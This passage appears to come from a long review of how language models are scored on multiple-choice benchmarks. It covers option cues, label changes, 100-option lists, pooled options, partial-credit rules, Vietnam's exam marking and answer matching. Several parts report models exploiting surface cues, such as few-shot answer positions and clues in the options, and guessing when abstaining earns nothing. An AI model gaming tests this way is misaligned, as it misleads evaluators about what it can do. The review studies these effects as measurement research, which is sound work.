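The models may have been drawn to whichever option stood out rather than to length itself. When Zhao and colleagues lengthened all the distractors and left the key short, models also tended to choose the key. Either way, equalising the options removes a flaw, and the effect on a model's score depends on which option stood out before. All the models date from 2024 or earlier and answered without reasoning first, so the size of the effect in current models is uncertain.

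### Changing labels and order

The letters and order of the options can also affect a model's choice. Nowak, Cadet and Chin (2026), in *ABCD*, showed this with NonsenseQA, a set of 1,000 items whose stems and options consist of random words. The key is a random option, so a model with no other cues should score about 25%. The prompt included five solved examples before each item. When the key was in the same position in every example and in the test item, some models scored above 95%. Their answers followed the pattern in the examples, and the reasoning of a few included it explicitly.

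To remove these clues, Nowak and colleagues replaced the letters with identical dashes and asked each model to write out the text of its chosen option. A small language model then found the option closest in meaning to each answer. Median scores on NonsenseQA fell by 12.5 to 52 points. Several models came close to 25%, but others stayed near 50%.

This is strong evidence that the new format removes a flaw, because nobody can know the answer to a nonsense question. On real tests, Nowak and colleagues measured how much each model's accuracy varied as they moved the correct answer to different positions. Across 13 models and five tests, the variance with dashes was on average about a third of the variance with letters, and accuracy fell only slightly. The benefit was largest on CommonsenseQA, where the ratio was 0.11, but there was almost no improvement on MMLU-Pro, where it was 0.99. Dashes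 leave the position of each option visible, and many models did best on MMLU-Pro with the options in their original order. Dashes also don't correct a bad distractor. Matching by meaning can confuse similar options, which is why the organisers of the cultural knowledge competition avoided it, but the risk is small as long as the model copies its option word for word.

*ReMedQA* (Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues, 2026) kept the clues but gave credit only to models that weren't affected by them. It presented each of about 3,150 medical questions in seven forms: the original, one with the key in position D, one without labels, one with Roman numerals, one that asks for the three incorrect options, one with the key replaced by "None of the provided options", and one without options. ReAcc is the share of questions that a model answers correctly in all seven forms. ReCon is the share for which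 it gives the same answer every time, right or wrong.

Across 11 models, those with high ordinary accuracy often scored low on these measures. Larger models were more reliable, but additional medical training didn't help. The measures are very strict, though. A model that gets 90% on each form could have a ReAcc of 90% if it always fails the same questions, or as low as 30% if it fails different ones each time. Also, only some of the forms are the same task. A doctor's answer shouldn't depend on whether the options have letters or Roman numerals, but rejecting three wrong options or recalling the answer unaided may take more knowledge than recognising it. A low ReAcc therefore combines sensitivity to format with gaps in knowledge that the original item didn't reveal.

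### A hundred options

Adding options lowers the score a model can expect from guessing, and *Pushing the Boundaries of Multiple Choice Evaluation to One Hundred Options* (Lee and Son, 2026) used up to 100. Models had to find the one Korean sentence with a spelling or spacing error. Each of the 30 sentences with errors appeared 1,000 times at every list length, with different distractors in a different order each time. Lee and Son kept a sentence as a distractor only if three spell checkers all accepted it, so the problem of a second correct answer, which affects MMLU-Pro, rarely arises here. The distractors were simple sentences in the easy condition and sentences of all difficulty levels in the full condition.

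| Model | Easy, 4 options | Easy, 100 options | Full, 4 options | Full, 100 options |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 100.0% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 85.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.5% | 98.1% | 97.3% | 71.7% |
| A.X-4.0 | 97.7% | 95.1% | 89.0% | 56.6% |
| HyperCLOVA X Think | 98.9% | 80.0% | 92.6% | 21.2% |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | 99.8% | 71.4% | 81.2% | 14.0% |

Correcting for chance makes little difference to these drops. Lee and Son conclude that the high scores with four options overstated what the models could do. Another explanation is that the longer list is a harder task. Suppose that a model judges each sentence separately and mistakes 1% of correct sentences for errors. The probability of at least one such mistake is 3% with three distractors and 63% with 99. The model's knowledge of spelling is the same in both cases, and it isn't guessing in either.

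The long lists also led some models to favor early options. In the full condition, HyperCLOVA X Think chose one of the first ten options 53 percentage points more often than the key was there, and EXAONE did so 31 points more often. To test whether prompt length was the cause, Lee and Son added four kinds of irrelevant text, each at either the front or the back of the prompt. For the two Gemini models and A.X-4.0, accuracy at 100 options varied by less than 14 points across the eight combinations. For HyperCLOVA X Think in the easy condition, it varied by 47 points, so its low scores partly reflect trouble with long prompts. A hundred options can separate models that all score near 100% with four, but a low score is harder to interpret. The results also come from a single task with only 30 target sentences.

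### Pooling options across questions

*Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues, September 2026) describes a way to add plausible distractors without writing new ones. The method combines the options from several questions about the same passage or topic into one list and asks the model to assign one option to each question. Because each option can be used only once, the probability of guessing all the answers correctly is (*M* − *N*)! ÷ *M*! for *N* questions and *M* options in the list. For five questions with four options each, this is about 1 in 1.9 million, compared with 1 in 1,024 when the questions are asked separately.

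All 18 models lost accuracy on every test they took. On QuALITY, which asks questions about long passages, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 95.5% to 92.3% and Qwen2.5-7B from 70.4% to 46.7%. Eltahir and colleagues call this drop the elimination credit. They reason that a model that recognises the right answer will also find it in the longer list, so any marks it loses must have come from ruling out a few bad options.

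They tested this by replacing all the distractors in the list with correct answers to unrelated questions. The list was as long as before, but every text model did at least as well as on the ordinary items, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. But unrelated distractors are also much easier to reject, which could hide some cost of the format. Another of their figures suggests there is such a cost. Between 82% and 97% of the models' choices on QuALITY were from the question's own four options, so other questions' options can account for at most 18 points of any model's loss. Qwen2.5-7B lost almost 24. On some questions it must have chosen the key from the original four options and then, with the same four still in the list, chosen one of the old distractors, which ruling out bad options can't explain.

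Pooling can also give a question a second correct answer. On QuALITY, three models screened the questions and found another possible answer in the list for 7.5% of them. When Eltahir and colleagues left out the affected groups, the share of groups that Gemini 3.6 Flash answered entirely correctly rose from 52.0% to 56.2%. So pooling removes some of the credit a model gets by eliminating options, but the drop in its score is an upper estimate of how much credit it had gained that way.

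The same lists can test whether a model can detect that an answer is missing. Eltahir and colleagues removed the correct answer to two of every five QuALITY questions and told the models to write "none" if a question's answer wasn't there. Seven of the eight open-weight models still picked an answer for 87% to 100% of the unanswerable questions, while Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for 17%. All the models ran with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, so they might do better with more reasoning. Including unanswerable questions removes a flaw that the other changes leave in place, the guarantee that one of the options is right.

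The result depended heavily on how the models could decline. When the same questions appeared as ordinary items with "none of these" printed among the options, every model gave fewer false answers, and the rates fell to between 10% and 56%. But 10 of the 11 models also wrongly declined more questions that did have an answer. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, for example, false answers fell from 28% to 12% of the unanswerable questions, while wrongly declined questions rose from 14% to 27% of the answerable ones.

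## The case for giving credit for partial knowledge

Rewriting the options can make an item fairer, but a response still earns either one point or none. Suppose two models answer the question about the phases of the Moon. One can rule out clouds and the Moon's rotation as causes, but can't decide between the Earth's shadow and the changing angle of view. The other has no knowledge of the subject and picks a letter at random. If both choose the changing angle, they get the same point as a model that could rule out every wrong option, and if both choose the shadow, they get nothing. In either case, the score doesn't show that the first model had partial knowledge and the second had none.

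Averaging over many items only partly makes up for the lack of partial credit. On a four-option test, a model that narrows every item to the key and one distractor, then guesses between them, scores about 50%. A model that reliably answers a third of the items correctly and guesses blindly on the rest gets about the same score. Someone relying on the answers would probably prefer the second model if it could indicate which answers were not guesses.

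Educators have proposed many other ways of marking. Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, reviewed 258 sources and found 21 rules for items with one correct answer. These rules award between −3 and +1 points per item. On a five-option item, a blind guesser can expect between −2.2 and +0.84 points depending on the rule, because the most generous rule gives 0.8 points even for a wrong answer. The review left out rules that ask test-takers to do more than choose one option. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested language models with several such rules, and with the most common penalty for wrong answers.

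### Six other ways to mark an item

In the formulas below, *n* is the number of options.

Negative marking, which dates from 1924, gives 1 point for a right answer, subtracts 1/(*n* − 1) points for a wrong one and gives 0 for a blank, where *n* is the number of options. With four options, a wrong answer loses a third of a point. The penalty is set so that a blind guess scores 0 on average.

In elimination scoring, the test-taker crosses out the options it thinks are wrong. The score is the number of distractors crossed out divided by *n* − 1, or 0 if the test-taker also crosses out the key. A version with a penalty gives 1/(*n* − 1) points for each distractor crossed out and subtracts one point for crossing out the key.

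In confidence-based marking, the test-taker gives an answer and a level of confidence. At low confidence, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one scores 0. At medium confidence the marks are +2 and −2, and at high confidence they are +3 and −6.

In probability scoring, the test-taker gives each option a probability, and the marker computes the Brier score:

Brier score = Σ (*pᵢ* − *oᵢ*)²

Here *pᵢ* is the probability given to option *i*, and *oᵢ* is 1 for the key and 0 for every distractor. The result ranges from 0, for complete confidence in the key, to 2, for complete confidence in a distractor. Subtracting half the result from 1 gives a mark between 0 and 1, where higher is better.

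Answer-until-correct marking lets the test-taker try again after each mistake. The score is (*r* − 1) ÷ (*n* − 1), where *n* is the number of options and *r* is the number still available when the test-taker picks the correct one. With four options, a correct answer earns 1 point on the first attempt, 2/3 on the second, 1/3 on the third and 0 on the fourth.

### The Moon item under every rule

The torn test-taker gives the Earth's shadow and the changing angle a 50% chance each, while the guesser gives every option 25%. The table shows the average mark each can expect by responding as well as possible under each rule, with the confidence-based marks divided by 3 so that the maximum is always 1.

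| Rule | Torn test-taker | Blind guesser | Torn test-taker if the guesser's mark is set to 0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact match | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Negative marking | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Elimination | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Elimination with a penalty | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Confidence-based marking | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Probability scoring | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Answer until correct | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

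Under both elimination rules, the torn test-taker does best by crossing out only the clouds and the Moon's rotation, which earns 2/3 of a point every time. Crossing out a third option would lower the average to 1/2 without the penalty and 1/3 with it. Under plain elimination, the guesser does best by crossing out two options at random. Half the time this leaves the key in place and earns 2/3 of a point, for an average of 1/3. With the penalty, each option crossed out at random has a 3/4 chance of earning 1/3 of a point and a 1/4 chance of losing a full point, for an average of zero.

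Under probability scoring, the torn test-taker has a Brier score of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and the guesser has 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. Under answer-until-correct marking, the torn test-taker is equally likely to earn 1 or 2/3, while the guesser is equally likely to succeed on any of the four attempts.

Only negative marking and elimination with a penalty give the guesser an expected mark of zero. Answer-until-correct marking gives the guesser half of the available marks on average. An evaluator who knows the guesser's expected mark can correct for this by subtracting it, as the correction for chance does for exact match. The last column of the table shows the marks after this adjustment, with full knowledge still worth 1. Negative marking and probability scoring then give the torn test-taker no more than exact match does. Plain elimination gives half a point, and penalised elimination and answer-until-correct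 marking give two thirds.

Several of the rules also reduce the effect of luck. On 100 items like this one, the torn test-taker's exact-match score would typically differ from 50 by about five points. Elimination and probability scoring would give that test-taker the same mark on every item, so an evaluator would need fewer items to distinguish it from the guesser.

### When claiming to know is worth the risk

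The marks in confidence-based marking determine how sure a test-taker should be before claiming more certainty. If it has a probability *p* of being right, its expected marks are:

low confidence: *p*  
medium confidence: 2*p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 2  
high confidence: 3*p* − 6(1 − *p*) = 9*p* − 6

Medium confidence has a higher expected score than low when 4*p* − 2 is greater than *p*, which happens when *p* is above 2/3. High has a higher expected score than medium when 9*p* − 6 is greater than 4*p* − 2, which happens when *p* is above 4/5. The torn test-taker should therefore claim low confidence. Claiming high confidence would lose it 1.5 points on average.

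Probability scoring goes further and makes an honest report the best one at every level of confidence. If the test-taker's real probabilities are *qᵢ* and it reports *pᵢ*, its expected Brier score, where lower is better, is 1 − Σ *qᵢ*² + Σ (*pᵢ* − *qᵢ*)². Only the last term depends on the report, and it is smallest when the reported probabilities equal the real ones. A test-taker evenly torn between two options would lower its expected mark from 0.75 to 0.5 by claiming to be certain of one.

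These rules measure both how much a test-taker knows and how well it judges its own knowledge. *The Reliability and Medical Students' Appreciation of Certainty-Based Marking* (Smrkolj, Bančov and Smrkolj, 2022) reports a trial of confidence-based marking with 89 medical students in Ljubljana. The average score hardly changed (79.8% for correct answers alone and 80.4% after adjusting for certainty), but many students changed places in the ranking. The students' most common concern was that somebody who knew less could get a better grade. Whether that is a fault depends on the purpose of the test. A hospital might well prefer a slightly less knowledgeable model that reliably flags when it needs help, but a researcher who wants to know how much medicine a model has learned would find the combined score hard to interpret.

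Negative marking can change how test-takers rank only if some of them leave items blank. When everyone answers every item, it is equivalent to the correction for chance, which keeps them in the same order. Pink, Meisel and colleagues (2026) simulated such exams in *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* and found that exactly the same candidates passed with and without the penalty, provided that the pass mark was adjusted to match. The usual penalty also gives little reason to leave an item blank, because answering an item with *n* options raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 1/*n*. Test-takers who can rule out even one distractor therefore gain on average by answering.

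With a larger penalty for wrong answers, a model must be more confident before answering improves its expected score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points, so that answering helps only if the chance of being right is above a threshold *t*. The usual penalty of 1/3 point corresponds to a threshold of 25%, while a threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 points and one of 90% requires 9. The proposal responds to an incentive to guess in current tests, where "I don't know" scores no better than a wrong answer, so a model that always guesses never does worse than one that admits uncertainty. Nine of the ten popular tests reviewed in the paper mark answers only as right or wrong.

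The paper also recommends stating the threshold in the prompt. Any particular penalty is somewhat arbitrary, and developers would find it hard to agree on one. If the prompt doesn't mention the penalty, the ranking will partly depend on which model happens to have the right amount of caution. Stating the threshold lets a single model do best at every threshold by adjusting its behaviour. Training a model to do this may be hard. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier attempt to train a single model on randomly varied thresholds. The developers concluded that the variation made it difficult for the model to learn a consistent strategy.

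### Trying the rules on 31 models

*Check The Scoreboard* applied all six rules to 31 models, using 1,000 items each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test. Each prompt explained how the answer would be marked. Because any change of prompt can reorder models, the researchers also ran exact-match scoring with reworded instructions. A new rule must change the ranking more than rewording does to show that it measures something different. The table shows how closely each ranking on ARC agreed with the original ranking, where 1 means the same order.

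| Change from the original test | Rank correlation on ARC |
| --- | --- |
| Numbers in place of letters | 0.98 |
| Options shuffled | 0.96 |
| Confidence-based marking | 0.95 |
| Negative marking | 0.94 |
| Reworded instructions | 0.93 |
| Probability scoring | 0.86 |
| Answer until correct | 0.86 |
| Elimination, with or without a penalty | 0.80 |

Negative marking and confidence-based marking changed the models' ranking no more than rewording did. Much of the reason is that on ARC and MMLU most models rarely left an item blank and usually reported high confidence. Negative marking can't change the ranking of models that answer every item. The models were more cautious on SuperGPQA, which is much harder.

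The result for probability scoring depends heavily on one model, GLM-4.6, which fell from 14th place to 30th. It scored 0.48, despite answering 97% of the items correctly under the ordinary rule. Leaving it out raises the correlation to about 0.91, close to the figure for reworded instructions. Llama 3.1 70B scored exactly 0, although a model that assigned 25% to every option would have scored far higher. Both models probably had trouble writing the list of probabilities in the required format.

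Elimination reordered the models more broadly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 shared first place on ARC under exact match but came 18th under elimination, as its score fell from 98.1% to 90.4%. This probably does not reveal partial knowledge. A model that crosses out every option except the one it would have chosen gets its ordinary score, so partial knowledge can only raise it. On ARC, only one of the 31 models scored higher under elimination. The others must have crossed out correct answers they would otherwise have chosen, or left in wrong options they could have rejected. Elimination scoring is useful for detecting this, but it tests consistency more than it rewards partial knowledge.

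On SuperGPQA, where partial knowledge should matter more, 20 of the 31 models scored higher under elimination. Some of that gain comes from guessing, since a blind guesser facing ten options can expect 0.10 under exact match and 0.28 under plain elimination. Eight models still scored above their exact-match results with the penalty, which removes this advantage. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, rose from 67.3% to 72.8%, so it could often narrow down the options on questions it got wrong. The prompt for the penalized version described a slightly harsher penalty than the scoring formula applied, which may have made some models too cautious.

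Answer-until-correct marking produced the largest changes in rank on SuperGPQA. GPT-5.2 rose from 18th place, with 39% under exact match, to 3rd, with 0.83 under the new rule. GPT-5 Nano fell from 4th, with 60%, to 13th, with 0.61. Most SuperGPQA items have ten options, and picking at random among the remaining nine after a first mistake would have brought GPT-5 Nano to about 0.78. Instead, it often repeated its answer even after the prompt said that the answer was wrong, so its low score reflects this repetition more than a lack of knowledge. GPT-5.2's second and third choices were much better than random.

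This rule also agreed best with users' preferences. The researchers compared each ranking with LLM Arena, a website where people ask questions and vote between two models' answers. In one comparison on ARC, the correlation was 0.79 for exact match, 0.86 for answer-until-correct marking, and 0.89 when models only had to review their first answer and decide whether it was right. That comparison covered only the GPT and open-weight models, 22 of the 31, so a gap of 0.07 is suggestive at best. Users may value a model's ability to respond to correction, which would explain the result without partial knowledge. Repeated attempts also raised the median amount of text that a model had to read on SuperGPQA from about 1,600 tokens to 45,700.

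### Learning from the choice of wrong option

All of these rules require new prompts. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, instead got more information out of ordinary multiple-choice responses by recording which wrong option each model preferred. Their starting point is an extension of item response theory that gives each option its own curve:

P(option *k*) = e^(*aₖθ* + *cₖ*) ÷ Σⱼ e^(*aⱼθ* + *cⱼ*)

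As before, *θ* is the model's ability. *cₖ* is how attractive option *k* is to a model of average ability, and *aₖ* is how quickly that attractiveness rises or falls as ability increases. In one ARC item, the key is "the Sun", and "Saturn" is a distractor that models with some relevant knowledge tend to choose. A model that chooses Saturn therefore gets a higher ability estimate than one that chooses an option popular only with the weakest models.

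Fei and colleagues added terms for three tendencies of language models that have little to do with knowledge: how sharply they concentrate their probabilities, which answer positions they favour, and what they default to when an item is too hard. They then estimated all the parameters jointly from the letter probabilities of 189 models on 31,554 items from 14 tests.

On average, knowing which option a model preferred gave about twice as much Fisher information about its ability, *θ*, as knowing only whether it was right. Fisher information measures how precisely the responses determine *θ*. An estimate based only on wrong answers ranked models almost as the full estimate did, with a correlation of 0.943. An estimate based only on right and wrong marks reached 0.979, so using only those marks loses little when ranking models on a very large test. The extra information is more valuable on short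 tests. With 41 well-chosen items, the method largely reproduced the ranking from all 31,554.

The estimates also agreed better with user votes. Across 48 models, the correlation with the Arena ranking was 0.866 for plain accuracy and 0.920 for the full method. But the basic formula, without the three added terms, had a correlation of only 0.766 to 0.831, worse than accuracy. Wrong answers reflect a model's ability, but they also reflect its preference for certain letters and its style of guessing, and a scoring method has to separate these influences before it can use wrong answers to measure ability.

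The method also has practical limits. It needs comparable probabilities for every option, which many commercial models don't provide, and Fei and colleagues had to switch off written reasoning to get them. It treats ability as a single quantity across 14 very different tests. It also compares a model's choices with those of stronger and weaker models, so it can rate a mistake as typical of good models without establishing why the model made it.

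### Items with several correct options

Partial credit seems most natural when a question has several correct options and the test-taker has to select all of them. Exact match gives 1 point if the model selects exactly the correct set and 0 otherwise. Another common measure, set overlap (the Jaccard index), divides the number of options that are both selected and correct by the number that are selected, correct or both. A third approach gives credit in proportion to the share of correct options found, but only if the model selects no wrong ones.

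*SPM-Bench* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses this third rule alongside exact match in a test about microscope images. It also proposes a harsher score that gives an imperfect answer at most 0.6 points and counts each wrong selection six times. The table compares the rules when the correct options are A and B.

| Options selected | Exact match | Set overlap | Credit for an error-free set | Harsher score |
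| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| A, B, C | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.24 |
| A, B, C, D | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.15 |
| C, D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Set overlap ranks the answer with one option too many above the answer with one too few, and the other two partial-credit rules do the opposite. Which order is better depends on the purpose. A doctor listing possible causes of a dangerous symptom would rather include one too many, while someone listing the drugs a patient can safely take would rather leave one out.

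The choice of scoring rule affects which model ranks first. On *SPM-Bench*, Qwen3.5-Plus had the highest exact-match score, with 83.2% against 79.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. When incomplete answers with no wrong options earned partial credit, Claude Opus 4.7 led by 91.2% to 86.5%. On the questions it didn't get exactly right, Claude earned an average of about 0.57 points and Qwen about 0.20, so Claude's mistakes were more often omissions. The published results for the harsher score are less trustworthy. An imperfect answer can earn at most 0.6 under that score, so Claude Opus 4.7, with 79.3% exact matches, can average at most about 0.92, but its reported average is 0.936. A language model also generated the questions and answers, so some of the answer keys may be wrong.

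Exact match can give a very low score to models that know most of the material. *SATA-BENCH* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,604 questions with at least two correct options each, on subjects such as law, news and biomedicine. OpenAI's o3 had the highest exact-match score of the 27 models tested, but it selected exactly the right set only 41.8% of the time. Yet 87.5% of the options it selected were correct, and it found 81.2% of the correct ones. GPT-4.1 did slightly better than o3 on set overlap. Llama 3.1 70B had an exact-match score of 17.9%, although almost 90% of its selections were correct. On average, it selected about one option too few.

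To find out how much of the problem was deciding how many options to select, Xu and colleagues told three models how many were correct in each question. The models' average exact-match score rose from 33% to 54%. The hint also makes the task easier, so the additional correct answers may not all reflect knowledge that exact match had missed. With six options, there are 57 possible sets of two or more but only 15 sets of exactly two. Still, many of the failures evidently came from uncertainty about how many options to select, which is a different weakness from not knowing the law or the news.

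A partial-credit score is hard to interpret without knowing the scoring rule. *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum* applied more than two dozen published rules to the same 1,931 student responses, and the average mark per item ranged from 0.50 to 0.98 depending on the rule.

### Vietnam's marking scheme

Vietnam's education ministry gives less than proportional credit for partly correct answers in its redesigned national school-leaving exam, which 1.13 million candidates took in 2025. In one part of the exam, each question consists of four statements that candidates mark as true or false. Getting one, two, three or four of them right earns 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00 points. A candidate who gets three right therefore earns half of the marks, whereas most partial-credit rules would give about three quarters.

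*Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 21 of these exams and marked their answers by the official rules. Every model scored lower than it would have with proportional credit. The gap ranged from 0.020 points per question for GPT-5.5 to 0.159 for InternVL3.5-8B, the weakest model. Qwen3.5-27B judged 92.6% of the statements correctly but earned 0.884 points per question. On the 2025 history exam, using the official rules instead of proportional credit lowered it from the 90th percentile of candidates to the 77th. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because the human marks follow the official scale in both cases and many candidates would also have gained from proportional credit.

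The argument for paying less than a proportional share is that partial success is easy to achieve by luck and that the knowledge behind it may be unreliable. Someone who flips a coin for each statement has a 5 in 16 chance of getting at least three right. With proportional credit, the coin-flipper would average 0.50 points per question. The official scale reduces this to:

(1 × 0 + 4 × 0.10 + 6 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.50 + 1 × 1.00) ÷ 16 ≈ 0.31

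Exact match, which gives credit only when all four answers are right, would reduce the expected score from guessing to 0.06. The Vietnamese scheme is thus a compromise that gives some credit for a near miss but keeps a large reward for getting the whole question right.

This compromise makes the mark depend on how correct judgments are grouped. A model that judged 93.5% of statements correctly, as Claude Sonnet 5 did, could earn from 0.869 points per question if its mistakes fell on different questions to 0.932 if they fell on the same ones. Nguyen and colleagues regard this as a strength, since an institution may not want to certify knowledge that it can't rely on. But their own results include a case where the scheme rewarded the wrong test-taker. On the 2026 biology exam, Qwen3.5-27B and a fixed answer of "true, true, false, false" to every question each got 11 of the 16 statements right.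 The model got two or three statements right on every question and earned 1.75 points, while the fixed answer happened to get two questions completely right and earned 2.35.

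## The case for removing the options and comparing answers by meaning

Partial credit changes how many points a choice is worth, but the model still chooses from a list. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues propose removing the list. They argue that picking the right option is a different task from producing a right answer, and that people mostly use language models to produce answers. Under their method, the model being tested receives only the question, without options, and a second model decides whether the response means the same as a reference answer.

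### Choosing an answer and producing one

Chandak and colleagues treat marking as deciding whether a response belongs to the set of all correct answers to the question, however they are worded. In a multiple-choice test, the model instead only has to separate one correct answer from a few wrong ones.

Choosing the best of several given options is easier than verification, which means deciding whether a single proposed answer is right. A model that could always verify answers would pass any multiple-choice test by checking each option in turn. But a model that always finds the best of four options might be unable to judge one answer by itself, because it can no longer rely on one of the options being right.

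Producing an answer is usually harder still. If a question has only one correct answer, a model that can produce it can also verify other answers by comparing them with its own. A model that can only verify would have to try one answer after another until it found one that passed. When many answers are correct, though, producing one can be easier than verifying one. For example, it is easy to draw two networks with different structures, such as by adding a line to one of them, but it can be hard to tell whether someone else's two large networks have the same structure.

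These arguments are about ideal solvers. Real options can also contain clues to the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the correct option more often than chance without seeing the question.

One of their examples from MMLU-Pro shows how the options can affect a model's answer. The question asks for the total change in entropy when half a mole of nitrogen doubles its volume in a reversible process at constant temperature. The gas gains about 2.88 J/K and its surroundings lose the same amount, so the total is zero. Gemma 3 27B calculated only the gas's share. Without options, it answered 2.89 J/K. With ten options, it calculated 2.88, didn't find that number in the list and picked 3.2 J/K as the closest. Both answers are wrong, but only the free response reveals the mistake, because the model never calculated the 3.2 J/K it picked.

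*Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* reports that this is common. It compared 27 models on 15 tests with and without options, and found that the wrong option a model chose often gave a misleading picture of its mistake. Reasoning models were especially good at exploiting options they saw before they started reasoning. Making the distractors harder didn't reliably remove this advantage, which suggests that better-written options won't be enough.

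### How a matcher marks an answer

Answer matching uses only questions that make sense without their options. The tested model sees the question alone and writes its own answer. A reasoning model can reason first, but it must put its final answer between two markers, and only that part goes to a second model, called the matcher. The matcher receives the question, the reference answer (usually the option originally marked correct) and the response, and returns 1 for a match or 0 otherwise. The tested model's score is the proportion of 1s.

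Under the matcher's instructions, a response matches if it contains at least as much information as the reference, in any wording. It can be more specific, such as "Labrador" when the reference is "dog", and it can add other correct answers. A number must be within 1% of the reference. The matcher is also instructed to judge only whether the response matches the reference, not whether it is correct.

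The reference answer to the Moon question would be "The changing angle from which we see its sunlit half". The answer "As it goes round us, we see more or less of its bright side" would be marked correct, and "The Earth blocks the sunlight" would be marked wrong. Both judgments require only comparing the answer's meaning with the reference, not knowledge of astronomy.

Grading is harder without a reference answer, because the judge has only the question and the response and must work out the cause of the phases of the Moon itself. If it has learned the common misconception, it will mark the Earth's shadow as correct. When Chandak and colleagues tested models of various sizes on MMLU-Pro and on maths problems, the models were about as bad at verifying answers as at producing them.

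A judge would still be the better choice for some questions. If the task is to draw any network that contains a loop, a program can easily check for a loop, but a single reference drawing is of little use because many other drawings are also correct.

### Agreement with a maths checker

To test whether matching gives the right marks, Chandak and colleagues needed questions whose answers could be marked independently. They used MATH, a set of competition problems, because a rule-based program can check whether two mathematical expressions are equal. Zhang and colleagues had already made a multiple-choice version of MATH, as they had of GSM8K. Chandak and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B, a model from 2024, on the hardest of the five levels. For each question, they compared the mark from each method with the program's mark for the model's free response.

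They measured agreement with Scott's π. It has the same formula as Cohen's κ, which the BenchMarker audit used, but a different value for the agreement expected by chance:

*Pₑ* = *m*² + (1 − *m*)²

Here *m* is the average of the shares of answers that the two methods mark as right. A π of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose a model is right on 70% of the questions and a useless marker gives every answer a point. The marker agrees with the correct marks 70% of the time, but *m* is 0.85 and *Pₑ* is about 0.75, so π is −0.18. Cohen's κ would be 0, because it works out chance agreement from each marker's own rate. For the same observed agreement, κ rises as those two rates move apart, so it can overrate a marker that is consistently too generous, a problem Scott's π avoids.

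| Method | Scott's π on MATH |
| --- | --- |
| Answer matching with DeepSeek V3 | 0.98 |
| Answer matching with Qwen3 1.7B | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 as a judge without a reference answer | 0.72 |
| Each option checked separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple choice | 0.26 |
| Option-likelihood scoring | 0.07 |

A matcher with 1.7 billion parameters did much better than a judge with 671 billion, so having the reference answer mattered far more than model size.

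When the model checked each option separately, it had to accept the key and reject every distractor to get the point. Its accuracy was about 50%, close to the 52% from answer matching. But π was only 0.43, so many of the points were for different questions, and the method was unreliable for identifying which questions the model could answer.

In 85% of the cases where the ordinary multiple-choice and free-response marks disagreed, the model had chosen the correct option but given a wrong free response. These figures imply that the two marks differed on about a third of the questions. Lucky guesses can't explain all of these disagreements. If the model had solved 52% of the problems and guessed blindly among four options on the rest, π would have been about 0.75.

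The comparison does favour answer matching in one respect. The matcher and the maths program mark the same text, so their marks differ only if one of them marks it wrongly. The multiple-choice mark comes from a separate attempt, and a model that solves half of such problems may well solve one on the first attempt and fail it on the next. Even two free-response runs wouldn't agree perfectly, so the agreement between them would be a fairer upper limit for multiple choice than 1. Still, chance variation between attempts should produce errors in both directions about equally often, and these errors were mostly in one direction.

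### Agreement with people

Programs can compare mathematical answers easily, so the more important test used answers in ordinary language. Chandak and colleagues collected free responses from GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 32B to 800 questions from MMLU-Pro, 200 for each model, and to all 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Two of the researchers independently marked every response against the reference answer, using web searches and calculators. They spent about a minute on each MMLU-Pro question and five minutes on each GPQA question, which had four responses to mark. They also rated whether each question was specific enough to answer without options and had only one correct answer, and kept the questions that met both criteria.

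Recent matchers agreed with a human marker almost as well as the two humans agreed with each other. Even Qwen3 4B, a small model, came close. Judges without a reference answer did worse, and multiple choice did worse still. In more than 80% of their disagreements with the humans, the best judges had accepted a wrong answer.

The human markers could only compare each response with the reference, because few people could check graduate-level questions in so many subjects. Their marks therefore show that matchers compare texts much as people do, not that the references are correct. This also puts the judges at a disadvantage, because when the reference is wrong and a judge rightly accepts a different answer, the comparison counts that as the judge's error.

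Later work with newer models supports the claim about comparing texts. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) marked responses by a majority vote of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each given the reference answer. On 200 responses, the vote had about 95% agreement with human marks. *SanSi* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 mark 500 answers a second time, with reworded instructions and the answer placed before the question, and 97.4% of the labels stayed the same.

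### Rankings and costs

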